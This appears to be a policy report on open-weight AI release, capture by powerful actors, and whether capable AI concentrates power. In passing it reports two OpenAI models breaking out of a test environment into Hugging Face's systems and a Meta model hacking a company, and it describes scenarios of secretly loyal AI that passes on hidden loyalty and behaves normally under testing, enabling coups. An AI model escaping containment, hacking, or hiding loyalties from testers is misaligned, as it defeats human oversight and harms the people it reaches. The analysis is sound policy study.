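# Whether open-weight AI developers can prevent powerful actors from capturing their models

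## What open-weight release gives away, and what capture means

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so users need no account with the developer and no permission. Most of the best-known AI systems are closed. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Some developers publish weights so that people don't have to depend on a company or a state. But armies, ministries and large companies can download the same files, and they have far more computing power to run them.

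### Weights and the hardware that runs them

A language model's weights are the fixed numbers it uses to calculate the next fragment of a text. During training, the developer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights has the result without repeating the work. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its skills or behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost.

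The downloader still needs inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. Memory is usually the tightest limit, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of a graphics processor or a similar chip. A home computer is enough for small models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The group added that developers tune small models to particular benchmarks more often than large ones, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

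Almost no household could run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Most are stored in a four-bit format, and together they take up about 1.56 terabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about fifty cards to hold them. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of the network) for each fragment of text, which reduces calculation but doesn't save much memory, because the next fragment may need different experts. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, the easiest set-up is eight data-centre chips from NVIDIA or AMD. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more.

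A person without such a machine can rent one, or pay a company that already runs the model. Either kind of host can turn a customer away, but the customer can then take the same model to a rival host without asking the developer.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Outsiders' access to it varies. Bengio and colleagues describe a range from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services where customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights.

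An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence allows. Some developers use permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that allow almost any use. Others add a behavioural-use clause, which forbids specific uses such as weapons or surveillance.

Open-source AI has to meet a stricter standard, set by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Anyone must be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it for any purpose without asking permission, so a developer who bans military use does not meet the standard. Besides the weights, the developer has to supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records,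 may stay private if the developer describes it in detail.

Few prominent models meet that standard. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the models that volunteers checked while testing the definition. Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. BLOOM's makers published its weights, data and code, and the volunteers thought it would probably pass if its legal terms changed.

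Someone who has only a model's weights can run and alter it, but cannot rebuild it or see what the developer put into it, and so still depends on that developer for its successor. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that without data and code, the original developer's design choices become everyone else's defaults. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, says it publishes everything because the field's technical direction could otherwise be decided within a small number of companies.

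### The controls that end with a download

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the host runs or supervises, which gives the host nearly all of its power over users. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that a host can monitor usage, detect unusual activity, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's machines and its requests never reach the developer, so the developer loses all of these controls over that copy.

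| Control | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a customer | The host closes the account | No account exists; anyone with the file can run it |
| Monitoring | The host can log requests and look for odd patterns | Requests stay on the holder's machines |
| Limiting volume | The host caps each customer's use | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Overseeing fine-tuning | The host can screen or forbid it | The holder can retrain the model and strip out its safeguards |
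| Updating safeguards | One change reaches every user | The holder can ignore the new version |
| Investigating abuse | The host can trace use to an account | The developer has no records |
| Withdrawing the model | The host switches it off | The copy keeps working |

A developer loses control only over the copies that people download. If it also sells access to its open-weight model, it keeps every control in the middle column over its paying customers, but a customer it bans can download the model instead. Repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers. Removal does little against a determined misuser, who needs only one surviving copy.

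People on different sides of the open-weights debate agree that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. In July 2026 a group of companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open weights that conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose business rests on closed models, replied within days that he did not want a ban. He called harmless open-weight models a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", but also observed that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

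Releasing a model's weights gives whoever downloads them control over deployment, which means running the model to do work and includes choosing its tasks, users, instructions and limits. When a model is closed, its host has a say in all of these choices. The developer of an open-weight model still decides, before publication, what to train on, whether to publish and under which licence, and it can choose differently for its next model.

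### Why developers publish anyway

Some developers release open models in order to give up control. Nous Research, an American group that trains open models and builds software agents, wants to see powerful AI "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few". In late 2025 it still described its mission as supporting the "unrestricted availability and use" of open-source language models. A developer who means that literally can't consistently object to any particular user, including an army. It could still object if the privileged few gained an even larger advantage as a result.

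EleutherAI, the non-profit that made Pythia, focuses instead on research and education. It holds that decisions about the future of AI should not be "restricted to the employees of a handful of companies". Its stated goals are for independent scientists to be able to study large models and for the public to know what the models can do and what their risks are. These goals are easier to protect, because a researcher who studies a model loses nothing when a ministry downloads it too.

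Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, told TIME in an earlier interview that the biggest risk was "power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". His company turned to an open model in 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into its systems. Commercial American models refused to process the records of the attack, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, because the records contained live attack code and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead analysed more than 17,000 logged events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, so the sensitive data never left the company.

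This is about as clear an example as exists of the benefit of not depending on a host. But the company that benefited had engineers and hardware. A private person whom a closed model had refused would have had the same right to download GLM 5.2, but quite possibly no hardware to run it on.

Many others publish weights, or support those who do, for commercial or national reasons. The July letter is mostly about competition, lower costs and American leadership. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by early August, including OpenAI, which signed late. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that NVIDIA gains when many firms train and run models and none of them is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models and data. These interests change what would count as a failure,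 though they don't make the arguments wrong. For example, the signatories cite the US military's use of open-source software as evidence that openness works.

### Four kinds of capture

Capture means that a powerful actor gains use of a model, or control over its developer, in a way that defeats the purpose of the model's release. It takes four forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

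The most familiar form of capture is use that the developer opposes. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the model anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case to show how weak such terms can be. Here the developer has prohibited the use, and the difficulty is in detecting the breach and acting on it.

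A company can also turn the model into a product without following the terms of its licence. For example, a licence might let anyone sell services based on the model but require large firms to display the model's name. Such a firm could fine-tune the weights and release the result under its own brand without naming the model. The question came up in 2026 over the coding tool Cursor and Moonshot's Kimi. The developer may not object to the use itself, but it loses credit, money or both.

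Another problem is unequal gain, which requires no misconduct. A ministry with 8,000 suitable data-centre chips could run a thousand copies of Kimi K3 around the clock, at eight chips a copy. The owner of one gaming card cannot run any and must use a much smaller model, even though both downloaded the same file and complied with the licence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote some years ago that open models let more people work with AI without relying on a few rich companies, which may limit the concentration of power, but that many of those people lack the computing power to use the models at scale. A release meant to strengthen individuals relative to institutions could therefore fail even if every user obeyed the rules.

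Finally, a powerful actor can gain control over the developer and its next model. A government might offer chips or contracts on condition that its agencies get the next model first, or that the weights stay closed. Weights already published would remain public, but they would become outdated. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, so a user who stops receiving new releases falls behind quickly. Developers can also withhold weights without outside pressure. According to the same data, Meta published Llama weights for years but offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through a programming interface. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max while publishing the weights of other Qwen models.

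Can a developer that publishes weights limit any of these kinds of capture through its licence, its technical design or the way it organises itself? And does highly capable AI concentrate power in whoever controls its deployment, whether or not the weights are public? The second question would remain even if everyone obeyed the licences. Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a state has trained in secret and given only to its army and security ministry.

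## The theoretical case that capable AI concentrates power in whoever deploys it

Four arguments support the conclusion that more capable AI will concentrate power in whoever controls its deployment. They rest on scale, the replacement of people who could refuse an order, the obedience of AI systems, and AI's contribution to AI research. None depends on developers keeping their weights private.

The claim that AI concentrates power can be weaker or stronger. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, observed that some devices help establish a pattern of power, although people could have designed them to do otherwise. Risse's *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* gives the example of traffic infrastructure, which can assist many people and also keep part of the population in subordination. Winner thought that other technologies require a particular arrangement,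 as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. In these terms, AI *tends* to concentrate power if laws, competitors or different designs could offset its push in that direction, and *inherently* concentrates power only if no workable arrangement could.

### Scale

The argument from scale starts from the premise that models perform better when developers use more computing power to train them and users use more to run them. Since a few companies and states can buy far more computing power than anyone else, it seems to follow that they will always have the best AI. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same trained model, but those with more hardware can still run it for longer on each problem. Bengio and colleagues report that this extra running time has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

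More computing power may not give a lasting lead, however. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that diminishing returns will bring cheap models close to the best ones. Suppose that one developer spends the same amount on training every year while a richer rival's spending grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the effective computing power of both grows exponentially, though the rival's grows faster. A model's prediction error falls as a power of effective computing power, so the gap between the two errors is

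gap = A/P^α − A/R^α

where P and R are the effective computing power of the poorer and the richer developer, A is a positive constant, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. As P and R grow, both terms shrink towards zero. The gap widens for a while, then closes.

A year later, some of the same researchers proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that this result depends on the measure of performance. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions answered correctly, the developer with the fixed budget eventually catches up. On a measure without an upper limit, it catches up only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. That function grows very slowly, rising by only a fixed amount each time computing power is squared.

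An improvement in a model's accuracy can be small when measured on single steps and large when measured on long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard estimate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times the training compute. If one model gets 1% of its steps wrong and a richer developer's model gets 0.5% wrong, their success rates on a single step are 99% and 99.5%, and few users would notice the difference. But if a single mistake ruins the task, the first model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the richer developer's model has an even chance of finishing one of about 138. As both models improve, the difference on a single step vanishes while the difference in task length keeps growing.

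Falling prices are therefore a good reply to the argument from scale when a fixed level of capability is enough. Any cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a person who only wants to beat other people gains nothing from a supercomputer. But more computing power can still help a chess program beat another program, and much of politics is competitive in the same way. In a war, or an attack on a defended computer network, each side needs to be better than its opponent. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores best, by however small a margin, and say that their framework does not cover such contests. Their reassuring theorem is therefore least applicable to the contests that most directly decide who holds power.

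They also leave open what happens when the richer party uses its hardware to do more tasks instead of working longer on each one. This may be its clearest advantage, because extra time on a single problem soon brings diminishing returns, while a second copy of a capable model can do a second job. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. The range is wide because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand.

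Scale therefore tends to concentrate power, most strongly in contests and in work that many copies of a model can share. This tendency depends on continued spending. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify that spending, the gap in computing power may shrink.

### Substitution

Rich and powerful organisations have always existed, but they have needed people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how that need could disappear without a coup, a rebellious machine or any sudden jump in capability. For states and firms, their argument runs roughly as follows:

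1. States and firms serve people's interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because states and firms can't function without people's work.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the dependence on people's work, and also weakens strikes and consumer choice.
3. Competition pushes states and firms to adopt such AI even if their leaders would rather not.
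4. Therefore states and firms will come to serve most people's interests less.

Governments have always depended on people's work, so the dependence is easy to overlook. They need taxes, most of which come from that work. They also need police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and officials, who use their own judgement when applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even totalitarian states have had to staff their security services with people.

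Kulveit and colleagues conclude, though, that most people lose influence, which doesn't necessarily mean that a few people gain it. They expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee closely, so much of the power could pass to the systems themselves. A minister who can't follow what a thousand automated departments are doing has lost some control too. The claim that power goes to whoever deploys AI therefore also requires that deployers can keep their systems under control.

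In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments and companies that live on revenue from AI to lose their reason to invest in people. They draw an analogy with the resource curse, the finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue earns nothing extra by building schools. Drago and Laine propose tracking corporate taxes as a share of public revenue, which averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022. They would treat a rise towards the shares that oil states draw from their resource (about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia) as a sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold.

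Drago and Laine's own examples show that a government with no economic reason to invest in its people may do so anyway. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource revenue per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such rulers' policies to the threats they see to their own survival. Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, better supports the view that institutions can outlast a change in incentives.

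Drago and Laine answer that an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, whereas AI and robots could replace them too. If so, the threats that may have moved the Sultan of Oman would weaken along with the economic incentive. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on automating the security forces, which is a much more specific event than automating office work.

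The argument assumes that ordinary people gained political rights because rulers needed their labour. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the research and found support for three explanations of why they gained these rights. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when they needed mass armies. Industrial employers came to need educated workers. And where economic growth reduced inequality, the rich had less to fear from poorer voters, who would demand less redistribution. Automation could reverse these conditions by reducing the need for soldiers and educated workers and by increasing inequality.

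Von Knebel considers fear of revolt unlikely to be the main cause of democracy, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This seems too quick, because gun ownership is a poor measure of people's ability to strike or protest in large numbers. The same review also cites Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who described electoral reform as a way "to prevent the necessity of revolution". If fear did matter, automated policing would threaten democracy more than von Knebel's ranking of causes implies.

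Elites would not necessarily be able to take power back once their original reason for sharing it disappeared. By then, voters have parties and courts, and are used to having a say. Democracy may also be worth keeping for economic reasons, since one study in the review found that income per head rises by about 20% after a country democratises. However, part of that gain may come from educating workers, whom a fully automated economy would no longer need.

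Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reply most forcefully that adoption will be slow. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change their habits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their argument, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades". Drago and Laine picture a company that first stops hiring juniors, then lays off staff layer by layer from the bottom up, and may end with no human employees. This process can stall at any stage, and Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers among the things that could slow the replacement of office workers.

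According to Bengio and colleagues, people adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and by early 2026 at least 700 million were using leading systems every week. But an official who consults a chatbot still holds the office and can still resign from it, so usage figures are weak evidence of how far AI has replaced people. A slow transition gives voters and unions time to act while they still have leverage, but it doesn't change where the transition leads. A ruler also needn't wait for the whole economy to be automated, since automating the few institutions that could remove him would be enough.

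The main obstacle to replacing police and soldiers with AI is that they have to be physically present. Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that capable robots were further off than AI that could do office work. Davidson and colleagues reply that software alone can do much of what an autocrat wants, including surveillance, censorship and choosing which opponents to target.

### Obedience

Davidson and colleagues argue that capable AI could concentrate power by giving one person a workforce that obeys only them and can't refuse. A deployer can train an AI system to follow one person's instructions, and an organisation can fill thousands of posts with copies of that system. That person could then command the work of thousands without having to persuade any of them. At the extreme, this makes possible what the paper calls an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize a state.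 The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Human organisations are harder to command than copies of one AI model because their members differ. In 1973, two successive heads of the Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to support coups. Copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so whoever shaped that choice beforehand would not need to persuade anyone when giving orders.

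The loyalty could be open. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army buys robots under pressure from a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specifies which takes priority. Such robots would be able to carry out a coup even if nobody had planned one.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation helps to design its successor and passes the loyalty on, until the company sells a loyal system to the armed forces. Such a system would have to pursue one person's interests in situations nobody had foreseen and behave normally under testing. A backdoor,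 a hidden trigger that sets off some fixed behaviour, would not be enough. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that the deception researchers could train into models was still basic and easy to discover. It is uncertain whether detection will keep up. Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, but with access to the training data they might find traces that are hard to hide.

Both scenarios require an army to buy the system and testers to pass it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armed forces buy from several independent suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An army is also unlikely to buy systems trained to take part in coups, so a plotter would have to guess how ordinary military systems would respond to an order that nobody had trained them on. A wrong guess could be fatal, though a leader with exclusive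 access to better AI could use it to find out beforehand.

If a developer can train a system to obey one person, it can probably use the same technique to train it to obey the law and refuse that person. Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to do this in governments and armies, though they worry that the pressure will fail in an emergency. An obedient system gives power to whoever writes its instructions, but institutions can require that more than one person write them.

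In a small commercial example, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* recalls a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen a model's answers when customers appeared to be using them to train a competing system. The policy let the company use its product against some of its paying customers without telling them. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected to the secrecy, but they could object only because they had learned of the policy.

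Obedience also helps answer the common objection that intelligence is not the same as power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), remarking that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. This is a fair warning against assuming that whoever owns the most intelligent model will rule. But Stalin was powerful because millions of people did what he ordered, and obedient AI would likewise do what its owner ordered.

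### Feedback

According to the feedback argument, AI that can do AI research improves AI, and the improved AI does the research faster. The first project to automate its research starts this process first, so its lead grows, and a modest advantage could become overwhelming.

*AI-Enabled Coups* cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone brings as much progress as the previous three years did. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, from ChatGPT. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If progress sped up as much as Davidson describes, a lag of that length would matter much more, because it could amount to three years of progress at the earlier pace.

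Ordinary economics may reinforce a leading project's advantage. Davidson and colleagues compare advanced AI to a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could, because the initial investment is huge and each further customer costs little. They estimate that the cost of developing a leading model grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. A project with a large lead could use it to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their work. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons.

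The same report contains much of the evidence against concentration. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, so poorer groups can often copy a leading capability within one to two years. Only four groups trained models in the most expensive class between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty did so in the following years. Thieves may also steal a model's weights, which spreads its capabilities whatever the developer wanted. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless think the number of leading projects is more likely to fall than to rise.

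The argument is weakest where it assumes that better software alone can accelerate research. However quickly an AI system generates ideas, testing them takes chips, electricity and time. Bengio and colleagues say shortages of data and energy could slow progress before 2030, though they also consider a dramatic acceleration plausible. Davidson's own estimate implies a 60% chance that software brings less than three years' progress in those four months.

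The leader must also keep its discoveries to itself. Fogelson and colleagues allow that secret methods could hold competitors back considerably. Their theorem still applies as long as some progress reaches everyone, and developers with small budgets will eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit. But catching up eventually offers little protection, because a coup can succeed in days and a lead has to last only until its owner has used it to do something irreversible.

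### Rivals, resistance and whether concentration is inevitable

Competition among developers is the obvious remedy for a runaway lead, since several projects of similar strength could keep each other in check. Davidson and colleagues consider the danger much greater with only one leading project, because no outsider would have the expertise to audit its systems, and the government and the army would both depend on one supplier.

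Competition also pushes companies and states to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to companies that don't, and that states will face the same pressure from other states. Ten equal competitors could all dismiss their workers in the same decade. So although competition protects people well against one company's secret plot, it does very little to protect them from a general decline in the value of their work.

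Anyone defending the gradual disempowerment thesis also has to explain why the people losing power would accept the loss. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised opposition and conflict. People respond to the effects they expect a technology to have on them, often before those effects occur, and their response changes how the technology spreads. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's point that people decide whether to use what an invention makes possible.

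Kulveit and colleagues foresaw part of this objection. They write that voters might use the state to protect their economic position, but that companies profiting from automation would spend some of the profits on influencing the state. Neither they nor Jedlička can measure which force is stronger. Jedlička gives good reason to expect the public to resist these companies, but no particular reason to expect it to succeed.

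Fear of AI can increase concentration. Konwinski argues that, in the name of safety, a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced AI. He attributes this to the incentives of a few organisations and individuals, not to anyone's design. He says the internet stayed open, against the interests of large telecom and computing firms, because particular people designed its protocols so that anyone could build on them. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to their essay, they call nonproliferation (keeping a technology in few hands) brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they prefer to spread defences across society. Any concentration that comes from such restrictions results from people's choices and could have been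 avoided.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism (quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*). They still expect AI's downsides to mirror those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, "such as inequality" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their view therefore counts against inevitability and sudden upheaval, but it is compatible with wealth and influence shifting gradually towards large deployers.

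On this evidence, capable AI tends to concentrate power, but nobody has shown that it inherently does. That would require that rivals can't keep up, that laws can't bind the people who give the instructions, and that the public can't organise in time. The researchers most worried about concentration don't claim all of this. Drago and Laine explicitly reject the idea that concentration is inevitable. Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could reduce the risk of extreme harm from coups to very low levels. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but this doesn't prove that no such plan could exist.

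A narrower effect is close to inherent in capable AI. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, and does what its deployer tells it, the deployer can get that work done without those people's consent. Cheaper models and more competitors give this option to more organisations. Rules can limit what organisations do with it, but somebody has to enforce them. Those rules are easier to establish early, before AI can replace the officials and soldiers who would enforce them.

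## Whether publishing weights spreads power or moves it to the owners of chips

Publishing a model's weights lets more people use it, but doesn't give them more hardware to run it on. In August 2026, an investor, the head of Anthropic, a former White House adviser and a prominent AI researcher debated the implications on the social network X.

### The August 2026 exchange

The argument began when Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called this "completely false". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Baker's reply, in which he thanked Douglas for the correction and then made a broader complaint about Amodei's public warnings.

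In TechFeed's summary of that complaint, Baker saw only two ways to handle a dangerous technology. Society can leave it to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker preferred to spread it, borrowing an argument from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that betting on a single benevolent power has not usually ended well. Zuckerberg had just made concentration the main theme of a long essay. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

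Amodei replied on 15 August that this was "a false choice". He wrote that AI structurally tends to concentrate power, for reasons that have little to do with regulation and more to do with "the extreme implications of the scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power on them. Open weights "do help some", he wrote, but they "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps hardware providers. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Douglas had already argued that even fully open models don't solve inequality if a few well-funded laboratories hold the computing power.

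Amodei's remedy was fair institutions, which at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". He compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. He cited SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that Anthropic supported and that exempts developers below a $500 million threshold. He also favoured testing the strongest models most strictly, slowing them without constraining those catching up, and creating an overseer like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

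David Sacks, who co-hosts *All-In* and had recently left his post as President Trump's AI adviser, answered in a series of posts. He said Amodei believes the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks likened the proposed testing agency to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers. He said it would "create long queues" for model approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. TechFeed reports that he also cited the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that an industry obtains regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit while the public is too dispersed to object.

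Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI should be open, distributed and diverse by default, like the printing press and the internet. He added that a society needs AI systems with different values for the same reason it needs different newspapers and broadcasters. At a Paris trade fair in June, after the US government restricted Anthropic's strongest models, he said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of another LeCun speech from that year in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and took from it the warning that exaggerated fears could lead to regulation that destroys open-source alternatives.

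The printing press is a good comparison for access to knowledge, but it doesn't fit Amodei's point about hardware, because a model does more for someone with more chips, while a book is equally useful to anyone who can read it. In the replies that Kahn, Xataka and TechFeed report, Sacks and LeCun attack regulation and defend access, but neither explains why unequal hardware would not matter.

Amodei's answer to Baker is stronger on regulation. Kahn observes that San Francisco has strict food-safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. Large chains probably comply more easily than small ones, but the example shows that rules and competition can coexist. That may not hold in AI, where a few developers already lead and might help to write the tests.

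### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free rivals reduce what it can charge. In late July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on, because both had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*, from the business newsletter Signal/Noise, put its target valuation at $2 trillion. The belief that AI concentrates power in a few leading laboratories helps justify that valuation.

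But the same newsletter points out that Anthropic rents its computing power. One contract gives it 220,000 NVIDIA chips from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with ninety days' notice. If power belongs to whoever owns the chips, a competitor holds some of Anthropic's power. Amodei's phrase "those with the most compute" therefore covers companies that make chips, companies that own them and companies that rent them, and their interests conflict.

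Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, which is both Anthropic's competitor and its landlord. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the young companies such firms fund benefit from cheap models and light regulation. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to today's language models and would suffer if governments designed rules to fit the current leaders. Zuckerberg, whose argument both Baker and LeCun relied on, has his own open models to protect. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* finds it ironic that he warns about concentrated power when his platforms reach around 3.5 billion people a day.

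Some of Amodei's critics on regulation, who don't sell models themselves, would agree with him about hardware. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, which *Nature* published in 2024. They examined the model, data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power that go into an AI system. They concluded that openness can offer transparency, reuse and the ability to build on what exists. It can't provide the computing power, the paid labour or the route to customers, so by itself it leaves the industry concentrated.

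They also described how a company can gain from what it gives away. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free frameworks for building AI models. Outsiders who use one of these frameworks produce work that fits easily into the systems of the company that created it, and they learn skills that the company looks for when hiring. A company that publishes weights can benefit in the same way.

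Since 2024, open models have at least put pressure on the companies that sell closed ones. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the best models are nearly commodities, and that competitors only a few months behind give away what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Roughly as Amodei claimed, openness can therefore reduce the profits of model sellers while leaving hardware owners as strong as before, or stronger, since every free model needs chips to run.

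### A ministry and a citizens' group

How far publication shifts power depends on how much more a large actor can get out of the same model. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that

useful output = q × C^a

where q is the quality of the model, C is the inference compute its user has, and a describes how well additional compute pays off. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the output. If a is 0.5, it takes four times the compute to double the output.

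If a ministry has 1,000 times as much compute as a citizens' group and both download the same weights, q is the same for both and cancels out. The ministry's advantage is then 1,000^a, which is 1,000 if a = 1, about 32 if a = 0.5 and about 8 if a = 0.3.

Whether this is an improvement for the group depends on what each of them had before. The table uses a = 0.5.

| Before publication | Ministry's advantage before | Ministry's advantage after |
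|---|---|---|
| Only the ministry has the model | Unlimited, since the group has nothing | About 32 times |
| Both rent it from a few firms, each spending what it can afford | About 32 times | About 32 times |
| Both rent it, but the firms cap the ministry at 10 times the group's compute | About 3 times | About 32 times |
| Nobody outside the developer has it | None, since neither can use it | About 32 times |

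Publication helps the group most when the ministry already has the model. Even if the group was using an older public model half as good, the new release would cut the ministry's advantage from about 63 times to about 32. Baker and LeCun seem to have this case in mind, in which only a powerful few have AI.

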